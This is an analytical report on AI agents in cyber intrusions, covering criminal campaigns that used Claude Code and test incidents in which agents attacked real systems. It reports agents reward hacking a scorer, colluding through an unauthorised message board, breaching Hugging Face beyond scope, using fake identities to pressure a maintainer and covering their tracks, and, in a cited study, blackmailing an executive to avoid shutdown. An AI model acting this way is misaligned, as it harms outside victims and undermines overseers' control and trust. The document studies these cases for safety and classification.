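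The other change is that some processes run with nobody watching, but this is easier to overstate. Criminals have long used scheduled programs to copy files overnight, and the scheduled jobs that renewed stolen tokens for GTG-20006 may have needed no judgement either. The agents that rebuilt its malware are a better example of something new, because they had to respond to a failure that nobody had described in advance. GTG-50020 went further and set agents to test victims' live web applications without supervision, with permission to exploit any weakness they found.

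Anthropic itself cautions that people still make the decisions that matter most to them, such as whom to attack, how to make money and whether the results are any good. It also cautions that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins in its report. Autonomy makes attacks cheaper and faster, but a person directing a model step by step can do as much damage to a single victim.

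Anthropic says these cases are not typical, and Martin points out that the company gives no overall figures for misuse. In Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, a small minority had used Claude to move through a victim's network. The September report includes indicators of compromise, the lack of which was the main complaint about the GTG-1002 disclosure, but these cannot show how many of the decisions in an attack were made by a model.

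### Evidence from outside Anthropic

More of the evidence now comes from security companies. Hyrax's *Ransomware Affiliate Used Claude Code to Plan Intrusions Across Six Orgs* describes an August 2026 report by Gambit on a suspected ransomware affiliate who used Claude Code in intrusions into at least six organisations. The suspect again presented the work as an authorised security test.

In October, CrowdStrike published four campaigns from May to August 2026 in which attackers used Claude Code. kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер*, a Russian-language summary, gives some idea of what each operator left to the model:

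- An attacker who spoke Spanish and English targeted at least 15 medical organisations in Argentina and stole patient records from at least one. One agent chose the next step from a plan that the attacker had written in advance, and another carried it out.
- An attacker who probably spoke Chinese targeted government bodies in two countries and companies in Brazil and the United States. In one of the attacker's two systems, Claude Code could act almost independently. The other divided the work among specialised agents.
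- An attacker in Indonesia with limited technical skill got into several government domains with the help of more than 800 ready-made instruction files, mostly from public sources. From time to time the attacker had to push the model to keep trying.
- A Russian-speaking group stole data on the corporate clients of an American software supplier. One command started a seven-stage process that left Claude Code largely free to decide how to break in.

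The Indonesian case is the most useful of these for judging Anthropic's claim that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs. Unlike the extortionist of 2025, this attacker started with little skill and still broke into government systems. The human also had to supply the persistence, at least some of the time.

Another October disclosure is harder to assess. Straiker, a security startup, reported that a group called CyberCartel had used Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese model Kimi to coordinate attacks on financial institutions in Latin America. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* refers to details stolen from over 400 institutions. But Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026) describes the 400 as targets, and the database that Straiker found held only 4,493 records. Straiker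 named no banks, and Infobae concludes that the accusations and the scale of the damage need independent corroboration. According to Straiker, Anthropic revoked a compromised credential, so this may be another attack carried out through an uninvolved party's account.

Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that a Chinese-linked espionage group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days in October. The group's agents ran mostly on DeepSeek, along with a commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group got in and continued its work at nine of them, under 5%. Transcripts show the operator stepping in at decision points, much as GTG-1002's operators did. At one Greek government body, the operator supplied the old stolen keys that the agent used to get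 in.

Kaspersky, another security company, described a smaller campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, with a different division of labour. People broke in by hand, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. They then installed an agent, which gained control of the network's administrator accounts in three to four days. Neither of the two security companies depends on Anthropic's records, but both found the arrangement Anthropic describes, in which people set the goals and a model chooses the commands.

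### Whether any agent did harm that its operator had not wanted

None of the accounts of the four main operations, or of the other cyber cases in Anthropic's September report, describes an agent doing harm that its operator had not wanted. The agents often took steps their operators had not specified, but always in pursuit of a goal the operator had set, and with results the operator would presumably have welcomed.

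The attempt on the Monterrey control systems comes closest to an accident. Claude picked out a dangerous target that the operator had not been seeking and might not have recognised. VPNCentral, citing Dark Reading, describes a similar incident from the same campaign, in which a model that was supposed to check stolen credentials allegedly went on to list users and try other ways in. In both cases the agent went beyond its instructions. But calling either an accident would require some sign that the operator objected, such as an order to stop or a later complaint, and neither account includes one. The operator is unlikely to have minded, since the aim was to compromise every government identity in reach.

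These reports don't mention agents causing harm that their operators didn't want, but this is fairly weak evidence that it didn't happen. An agent might crash a hospital's server while its operator was trying to steal records quietly, or delete a database that an extortionist had hoped to sell. Investigators describing an attacker's campaign would probably list the damage as part of the attack, and the attacker would have no reason to correct them. To find such a case, someone would have to compare what the operator asked for with what the agent did, message by message. The Mexican files may be detailed enough to allow this, but the published accounts focus on how much the models helped.

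When a developer is also the operator, it can make that comparison itself. The clearest reports of unwanted intrusions come from developers' own tests, such as those described in Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*.

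## Intrusions by agents that no attacker directed

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents under test had attacked real organisations or people without a criminal or spy directing them. The agents stole passwords, copied private data and, in one case, invented people to pressure a programmer.

All three organisations were testing how well the agents could hack. In these tests, testers give the agent a made-up target to attack, usually by breaking in and retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. They switch off the classifiers that would normally block this work so they can measure what the model can do without them. None of the three organisations asked for an attack on a real target.

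An agent can cause harm that nobody intended for at least three reasons, and the choir volunteer's agent could provide mild examples. First, a person can set the agent up wrongly. The volunteer might connect it to the live website instead of a practice copy, so that its ordinary trial and error breaks the real pages. Second, the agent can exceed its task. It might repair the links and then redesign the concert calendar. Third, the agent can pursue its task by means the volunteer never wanted. It might get rid of the broken links by deleting every page that contains one. Only the first of these accidents would be entirely the volunteer's mistake.

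### A simulation with a live internet connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search that the company began after OpenAI disclosed its own case. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained access to real systems belonging to three organisations. An outside company, Irregular, had supplied the simulated networks. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. But the machines had internet access because the two companies had misunderstood each other.

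In one challenge, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real website and broke into it. It took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, which Anthropic considers the most serious harm of the three incidents. Claude eventually recognised in its written reasoning in all four runs that the system was real, but it did not stop.

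Mythos 5, a newer model, published a malicious package in the public registry of Python software so that the fictional company's systems would install it. It had reasoned early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026. The date was poor evidence, since any model in use long enough will encounter dates later than its training data. To open the account it needed, the model looked for an email address, then a phone number, then money to pay for the number. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model collected and used to gain further access.

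The third model, an unreleased research version, couldn't reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it concluded that the system was real and unrelated to the challenge, and stopped.

Anthropic judges the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that it mainly blames the software and procedures around the model. This fairly describes much of what happened, since Anthropic had asked for an attack, told Claude that it couldn't reach any real systems, and set no boundaries. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope.

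The explanation is weakest for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says that models that recognised a system as real kept going because they assumed it was part of the challenge. But its account describes this reasoning in only two of the four runs and gives no reason for the other two. Although a wrong setting let Claude reach the real company, it doesn't fully explain why Claude continued after recognising that the system was real.

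Anthropic also notes that only the newest model stopped on its own. It rightly treats this with caution, because there were only three models and each faced a different challenge. It says that even the Mythos 5 run fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed about its surroundings. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the time it published had not noticed the break-ins.

### The attack on Hugging Face

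Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. The company didn't know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

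OpenAI had set the agents challenges from ExploitGym, a collection of 898 tasks that each involve attacking a program through one specified flaw. The instructions were clear that only this flaw counted, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' chains of thought (the working notes they write before acting).

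Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of them, or 22%. ExploitGym's creators estimate that roughly 30 to 40% can't be done through the specified flaw. The two figures may differ because models obtained some flags by other routes. METR understands that OpenAI's scoring didn't check which flaw an agent had used.

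OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an internal service that supplied software packages, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved. Agents also got onto the internet and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of the workers that process its datasets, took production credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used customers' accounts at two other companies and attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure.

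About 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its usual safeguards reduced.

### What the agents were after

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models behind the attack had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's August report describes the motive in much the same way. METR reached a somewhat different conclusion, that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

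Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without solving it. They did not rely on this method because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to examine their transcripts and reject any flag obtained this way. They attacked Hugging Face hoping to find material that would show them how to get past this check. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

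METR had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 of the attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. METR had no time to check these labels in detail and thinks the two motives were often hard to tell apart, so it differs from OpenAI mainly in emphasis. On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing score by means that OpenAI had ruled out.

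Some of their behaviour doesn't fit that description, because it didn't improve their own scores. Agents shared discoveries freely, and some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own attempts but might give the others useful information. One agent, referring to another that acted as coordinator, reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective". No person had asked the agents to help each other, so they went beyond their task as well as cheating at it. OpenAI suspects the habit carried over from training in which it gave models a tool for working together and they benefited from collaborating.

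### Whether they recognised Hugging Face as real and off limits

Fortune's July article suggested that the AI hadn't known it was hacking. The article quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who had concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was exploring what it could do. METR's transcripts support Carreira's conclusion better than Fortune's suggestion, because agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

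METR found no agent that concluded that the attack was a legitimate part of its task, but it searched 10 to 30 transcripts at a time and may have missed exceptions. Nothing in its account suggests that the agents mistook Hugging Face for a simulation, as Claude did with its victims. A few agents held back. One refused to join what it called malicious activity, and another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, or manipulating a person to gain access. But over 90% of the 533 agents already on the board joined the attack. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Across all the transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

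METR could investigate only the dates OpenAI chose, and OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. METR also had to use agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, for much of the reading. METR noticed no lies from these agents but couldn't rule them out.

### What OpenAI called the cause

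In a post summarising its findings, OpenAI called the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Its technical report attributes the actions to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents that led them away from their tasks. It also describes reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the designers didn't intend.

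OpenAI's own evidence suggests that the habits behind the incident were not rare, even if they may rarely have occurred together. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received the reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents increasingly probed out-of-bounds parts of their environment, and serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply. OpenAI's training unintentionally rewarded these behaviours.

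Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that people also missed chances to stop the attack. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym test, but the person on call advised that they didn't need to stop it. In early July staff found that agents had taken over the package service, so they replaced it and made some repairs. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new message board running the next day.

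OpenAI's setup also contained mistakes, including the impossible tasks and a shared service that was supposed to keep agents apart. Unlike in Anthropic's case, the instructions were accurate about what the agents were allowed to do. The mistakes gave the agents a reason and an opportunity to cheat, but most of those that joined the attack did so despite having enough information to recognise it as cheating.

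### Deception in a British government test

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, in which each agent had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, including actions against real people and organisations.

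Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates aren't reliable estimates of how often each model would misbehave, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort.

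That agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several false identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent files and messages to real people, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run harmful code. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it says the margin was narrow in several cases.

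Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and AISI hadn't told them not to because it thought models with safety training didn't need the warning. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. AISI accepts that this may have encouraged the behaviour, but it can't be the whole cause, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had all the instructions they needed for the proper solution.

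It's less clear than in the Hugging Face case whether the agents recognised their targets as real. AISI calls its evidence so far "a mixed picture". Its technical report, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, describes the extent of the model's recognition as uncertain. The model's attempt to cover its tracks doesn't settle the matter, because an agent that took the whole exchange for a realistic exercise might do the same to fool the simulated people.

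According to AISI, the agent was trying to complete the challenge, and its deception was a by-product of its persistence. Of the three disclosures, this is the clearest example of an agent pursuing its task by means nobody wanted. The agent kept to its assigned goal, and the internet connection was working as AISI intended.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

A year earlier, Anthropic had published experiments in which models made threats that nobody had requested, whereas Claude wrote GTG-2002's ransom notes on request. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

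In the main scenario, the model handled email for a fictional company and had a harmless goal, such as promoting American competitiveness. The messages showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an extramarital affair. The model could send emails without approval. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in 12%.

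Lynch and colleagues then varied the scenario to find out what prompted the blackmail. Some models still used blackmail when the company's plans conflicted with their assigned goal but nobody was going to replace them. These models were pursuing that goal by unwanted means. Some also used it when they faced replacement by a model with the same goal. That is better described as exceeding the task, because nobody had asked them to stay in service. Blackmail almost disappeared when there was neither a goal conflict nor a threat of replacement. Explicit instructions not to use personal information as leverage reduced it substantially but didn't eliminate it.

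The scenario was contrived, as critics said. The experimenters put a secret affair, a threat and a deadline in a handful of emails and left the model few other promising options. They acknowledged that a model might treat the affair as something put there to be used. Summerfield and colleagues (2025), several of them at AISI, argued more broadly in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on AI scheming relied too much on anecdotes, often lacked proper controls, and described models in terms that assumed human motives.

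Lynch and colleagues had not claimed that the rates would apply to ordinary use, and said they knew of no such case in a real deployment. They were testing what a model might do under pressure, and a contrived test can show that a behaviour is possible. They also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. The difference is evidence against the idea that the model was only playing along with an obvious fiction, but it isn't conclusive, because a model's statement about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

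Later Claude models did much better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, reported misbehaviour rates close to zero on these scenarios. But this model also recognised tests more often, and misbehaviour rose in some evaluations when researchers suppressed its internal signs of that recognition. Part of the improvement may therefore come from being better at spotting tests, particularly well-known ones like this.

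Some of the criticism does not apply to the incidents of 2026, because nobody designed those tests to tempt an agent into attacking Hugging Face or deceiving a programmer. The incidents support the finding that a model will sometimes pursue an assigned goal by harmful means. They offer much less support for the finding about self-preservation, since some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face knowingly risked ending their own runs to help the others.

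## Whether misuse and accident stay distinct across the cases

Criminals and spies ordered some of the intrusions of 2025 and 2026, and agents carried out others during tests, though nobody wanted them to. The agents did much the same things in both kinds of case, such as scanning networks, collecting passwords and copying private data. The table covers four questions about the main cases. For comparison, it includes the Vietnamese campaign, in which Claude gave advice and people acted on it.

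| Case | Did a person want this harm? | Who carried out the steps? | Could the model tell that the task was harmful? | Did the agent go beyond its instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese infrastructure | Yes | People, with Claude's advice | Not reported | No sign of it |
| Extortion campaign (GTG-2002) | Yes | Claude did much of it, on the operator's orders | Hard to tell at first, plain by the ransom notes | No sign of it |
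| Espionage campaign (GTG-1002) | Yes | Mostly Claude, with human approval at a few points | Some runs probably couldn't, but any that planned the attack probably could | No sign of it |
| Mexican government networks | Yes | Mostly Claude, under frequent direction | Yes; it objected, then went ahead | Perhaps, at the water utility |
| GTG-20006 and the ShinyHunters affiliates | Yes | Agents, with people directing some of the work | Not reported | No sign of it |
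| Anthropic's tests | No | Claude | Two models eventually could; Mythos 5 had evidence but reasoned it away | Unclear, because the prompt set no limits |
| Attack on Hugging Face | No | About 700 agents | Yes; agents often wrote that it was off limits | Yes |
| AISI's test | No | Agents, mostly a single one | Unclear | Yes |

In the agentic cases, a model did much of the hands-on work whether a spy or a test engineer had started it, so knowing who carried out the steps doesn't help distinguish an attack from an accident.

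In these cases, agents overstepped more often when nobody wanted the harm. This is partly a matter of logic, because if nobody wanted a break-in, either the agent exceeded its instructions or the people who set it up made a mistake. The pattern may also come partly from reports that attribute all the damage to the attacker. The attempt on the Monterrey water utility is the only case in the table where a person wanted harm and the agent may have gone further than the request.

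Models sometimes recognised the harm and sometimes did not, whether or not a person intended it. Claude objected to the Mexican operator's story, and the agents at Hugging Face wrote that they had no permission, yet both went ahead. Mythos 5 and some of GTG-1002's sub-agents seem to have misunderstood what they were doing. This variation is the main reason the cases are hard to classify as misuse or accident.

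### A human aim in every attack

The simplest defence of the categories is that the table's answers are clearest on human intent, with a yes or no for every case, even where nobody has reported what the model could detect. Shah and colleagues also separate misuse from misalignment by "which actor, if any, has bad intent".

Whether someone wanted the harm also helps predict what they will do next. People who want it work around obstacles, as the Mexican operator did by changing approach when Claude refused. Those who don't want it will usually help to remove the cause. Anthropic, for example, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day it found transcripts suggesting that Claude had reached the internet during tests.

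People who classify incidents often start from this difference too. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which is about tracing agents back to their owners, first separates benign operators from malicious ones. If the operator was benign, it then classifies the incident by the source of the failure. In one example, a company tells an agent to reduce customer cancellations, and the agent discovers that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. The paper counts this as an agent-side failure. It counts a misconfigured agent, or one with far too broad a mandate, as an operator-side failure. Under this scheme, the attack on Hugging Face was mostly the agents' failure, and Anthropic's test incidents were mostly the operator's.

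The OECD runs a monitor that automatically collects and labels AI incidents. Its definition of an incident, quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system. OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) describes Claude as "being misused by hackers", while OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the test breaches to a malfunction. These labels aren't the OECD's official views, but they readily place the two cases in different categories. "Malfunction" describes the tests poorly, though, because people had misconfigured the machines and Claude was attacking at their request.

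The categories are harder to apply among the "no" answers. Shah and colleagues define a mistake as a short sequence of outputs that causes harm the system didn't foresee, such as overloading a power line that needed maintenance. Mythos 5 didn't foresee the harm either, if its written reasoning is a fair guide, but its effort to publish the malicious package was long, so its case falls between a mistake and misalignment. Opus 4.7 is closer to misalignment because it recognised that its target was real, but in two of its four runs it also assumed that the target was part of the exercise. "Accident" covers all of these cases but describes them only loosely.

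*Who Owns This Agent?* looks for the source of a failure only when the operator is benign, and sorts malicious cases by their target. It therefore has no obvious place to record that Claude wrote GTG-2002's ransom notes when its training should have made it refuse.

### Krueger's objection to the dichotomy

David Krueger, an AI researcher, thinks the distinction between misuse and accident was always misleading. In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post online by February 2023, he argues that most existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) is structural, like climate change. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly because they gain from it while everyone else bears much of the risk.

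Krueger says that calling the resulting disaster an accident absolves the people who built the system, even though they should have known better and some almost certainly did. He also objects to calling it misuse, because that suggests they meant to cause it, when practically nobody wants to destroy the world. He later clarified that he mainly objects to treating the two words as a dichotomy, and much less to the words themselves.

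Several people replied that an accident can be somebody's fault. People blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes, and the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant that partly melted down, assigned plenty of blame. On this view, "accident" means that nobody intended the result. Another commenter answered that road-safety specialists are abandoning the word because it suggests that nobody is to blame.

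Krueger's point about misuse doesn't apply to the intrusions. It depends on the stakes being extinction, which almost nobody wants, whereas many people want to steal passwords. GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 are close to the villains he thought the word "misuse" wrongly brought to mind.

His point about accidents fits much better. OpenAI's staff missed several chances to stop the agents before they attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic says that checking internet access beforehand and watching the logs in real time could have prevented its own incidents or made them less likely. Calling these incidents accidents leaves this out, so we should also ask whether people had a fair chance to prevent the harm. The same question applies to misuse, since a developer can be careless about catching spies. None of this makes it wrong to say that OpenAI didn't want its agents to attack Hugging Face.

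Later in the discussion, one commenter raised a more serious objection, that there is a "pretty solid" line between an AI doing what its designers specifically intended and doing what they never wanted. The commenter had also described two countries that each order an AI to win a war, and everyone dies in the crossfire. Someone, apparently Krueger, replied that neither side's designers had intended that outcome, and that intentions are "perhaps best thought of as incomplete specifications".

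In the Monterrey case, the operator was after government identities, but Claude also tried to reach industrial equipment at a waterworks. There may be no fact of the matter about whether the operator wanted that, because the operator seems not to have thought about industrial equipment at all. The "yes" in the table is therefore well supported for the theft of records but much less so for the attempt on the waterworks.

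One commenter proposed a rule for mixed cases, using the example of someone who tries to become dictator with an AI he can't control. The commenter argued that this is an accident, because the person's aims make no difference if the AI won't carry them out. By this rule, Monterrey would remain misuse, since breaking into the control systems would probably have served the operator's aims. If an extortionist's agent crashed a hospital's server by mistake, the crash would be an accident within a crime. That description seems sensible, although the harm to the hospital would be the same either way.

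Another reply compared AI with guns. A school shooting, a war and a fatal mix-up between a real gun and a prop all involve guns, but safety on film sets does little to prevent wars. Someone objected that AI is not much like a gun. The comparison is weaker for an agent, because Claude chose many of the steps in these attacks, while a gun doesn't choose its next target. It still shows that the same tool can cause deaths for different reasons.

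### What a structural reading explains

Shah and colleagues call a harm structural if no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented it.

GTG-1002's campaign fails this test, since it would not have happened without its operators. The attack on Hugging Face probably fails too, although it is a stronger candidate because it involved hundreds of agents, and METR found that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Nearly all of them ran the same model, and better training of that model, or a package service that really kept the agents apart, might well have been enough to prevent the attack.

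The spread of ready-made scaffolding passes this test. Banning GTG-1002's accounts couldn't stop others from downloading the public frameworks that Anthropic describes, and withdrawing one framework would leave the rest. Even if Claude refused every harmful request, an attacker could connect the scaffolding to another model, as the group that ran its agents mostly on DeepSeek did. The people who publish such frameworks may well want to help honest security testers. A structural reading can therefore explain why this kind of attack became common among the groups Anthropic investigated, while a list of guilty operators can't.

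Anthropic also says that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it, because a lone criminal with an agent can now do what once took a skilled team. This makes misuse harder to trace even when it is clearly intentional.

The test incidents also have a structural side. Developers need realistic tests to find out how well a model can hack, but realism increases the chance of hurting someone. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks. We can't work out which agent stole whose passwords from competition and incentives, so for a particular intrusion we still have to ask what the people involved wanted and what the model did.

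### Ngo's coalitions

Richard Ngo questioned the distinction for a different reason in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, an October 2024 talk based on research he had done at OpenAI. The talk predates all of these cases. As long as AI systems are tools, he said, people use them to do harm. Once they become agents, misusing one basically means telling it to go off and act by itself. From then on, he said, misuse and misalignment look alike "except for the very first bit".

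Ngo argued that the technical work overlaps too. Watching users for bad intentions requires much the same tools as watching models for bad behaviour. Finding a trigger that an attacker has hidden in a model is similar to finding the conditions under which a deceptive model would change its behaviour. A person who persuades a model to do something harmful poses a similar problem to a model that persuades another model to do so.

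The test incidents support the last comparison surprisingly well. Agents at OpenAI joined the attack on Hugging Face after reading other agents' messages, and sometimes cited their peers' participation as a reason. In AISI's test, later agents used accounts that an earlier agent had advertised. Anyone trying to stop this might reasonably use ideas from work on stopping human manipulation.

Ngo argued that, for governance, the type of actor often matters more than whether a person or an AI is in charge. He thinks states have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, although people usually discuss these weapons as a misuse problem involving terrorists. Openly released AI might help terrorists, but it could also be useful for defence against a state that already has its own AI. He proposed that researchers think about "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AIs that try to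 grab power illegitimately. These would range from terrorist groups to much larger actors, and knowing who was in charge would usually be unnecessary.

This view has some merit from the victim's side. When Hugging Face discovered the intrusion, it didn't know whose agent was responsible. A theory about who wanted the attack would have helped the company little while it was under way.

But in the attacks in the table, people were involved after "the very first bit" too, at points in the middle and especially at the end. GTG-1002's operators had to approve each escalation, and ShinyHunters affiliates decided how to make money from what their agents had taken. Ngo's description may yet prove to be a good forecast. It would fit better if operators gave an agent one instruction and left it to work alone, and some of the 2026 attacks came closer to this.

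The coalition is also hard to identify in the test incidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated and took credentials, but they wanted a passing score, and power was at most a means to it. OpenAI's staff launched the agents but didn't want the attack. If the staff belong to the coalition, the term covers people who were trying to run an honest test. If they don't, the coalition consists only of agents, and "misaligned agents" describes it just as well.

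Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, give a reason to keep the categories apart that Ngo's analogies don't address. They argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with people's goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think other approaches could in principle avoid this. They are writing about future AI far more capable than these agents, but the same trade-off applies here. An agent that followed its operator's wishes more faithfully would have left Hugging Face alone, but it might also have spied more reliably for GTG-1002. Someone who treated misuse and misalignment as one problem could overlook that added risk of misuse.

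### Splitting the question into dimensions

Another response is to stop looking for a single label and record several facts about each case. The best-known scheme of this kind comes from Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, a project based at MIT. The March 2026 version collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts them by three causal factors:

- **Entity:** a human, an AI, or "other", which covers both interaction between the two and cases where the cause is unclear.
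- **Intent:** whether the risk is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal, or the source doesn't specify.
- **Timing:** before deployment, after it, or "other", which covers both phases and unspecified times.

The coder must choose exactly one level for each factor. Slattery and colleagues designed this scheme for descriptions of risks, but MIT's AI Incident Tracker also applies it to real events, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

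GTG-1002 is easy to code for timing, because the group used a publicly deployed product, but harder to code for entity. The operators' decision to attack suggests "human", while Claude's execution of most of the steps suggests "AI". "Other" is probably the most accurate choice because the harm came from the two together, but that code also covers unspecified causes, so a well-documented division of labour would look the same as a gap in the evidence. Slattery and colleagues put 21% of coded risks under "other" and acknowledge that many risks arise from a combination of human decisions and AI behaviour.

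The scheme codes entity and intent separately, but the code for intent depends on which entity the coder chooses. If the entity is human, the theft was intentional because the operators expected it. If the entity is Claude, the code also depends on which outcome the coder considers. Claude expected to get into the systems, so the break-in was intentional. But a sub-agent that mistook the work for a security test didn't expect to harm an unwilling victim, so that harm was unintentional.

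The coding scheme does show a difference that the word "accident" hides. The agents at Hugging Face expected to break in and did so in pursuit of a goal, so the natural codes are "AI" and "intentional". Mythos 5 believed that its package would reach only simulated machines, so the harm to real ones was unintentional. Timing is hard to code at Hugging Face, because most of the agents ran an unreleased model and the rest ran one that was already public.

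*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) records the causal role separately, as one of four options that include an agent acting and a person acting on a model's output. Agents acted in 380 of its 487 records, or 78%. Sorting by causal role groups GTG-1002 with the attack on Hugging Face and separates both from the Vietnamese campaign. This helps someone studying how agents operate, but it doesn't show whether anyone wanted the harm.

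*A double-edged bleeding edge*, from the security company Sophos, divides the malicious use of AI into three levels by how much the AI does. In AI-generated attacks, a model produces material such as a program or a deceptive email, and a person takes over from there. In AI-augmented attacks, a model adds to an existing capability while the attack is running, as with the document-stealing malware used against Ukraine. In AI-orchestrated attacks, a person sets the goal and the agent carries out the steps. Sophos compares this last level to a car in which the AI drives and the human passenger sets the destination.

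Sophos calls GTG-1002 the fullest documented example of AI orchestration. This seems right, although a human had to approve several of the steps. Sophos places the Mexican intrusions at two levels, because the operator used models to write scripts and also let Claude run parts of the attack. Two levels reasonably describe a long campaign, but they don't quite give defenders the "fast, unambiguous label" that Sophos hopes the scheme can provide during an attack.

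The test incidents have no obvious place in Sophos' scheme. Its other main category is the malicious targeting of AI, as when an attacker poisons software that a coding agent will install. Nobody used OpenAI's agents maliciously or attacked them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) identifies a similar assumption in ordinary security reporting, that an incident involves a malicious attacker and a victim whose system has a weakness. The attack on Hugging Face had a victim, a weakness and an intrusion, but no malicious person. A scale of AI involvement can replace the question of intent only in cases where somebody has already determined the intent.

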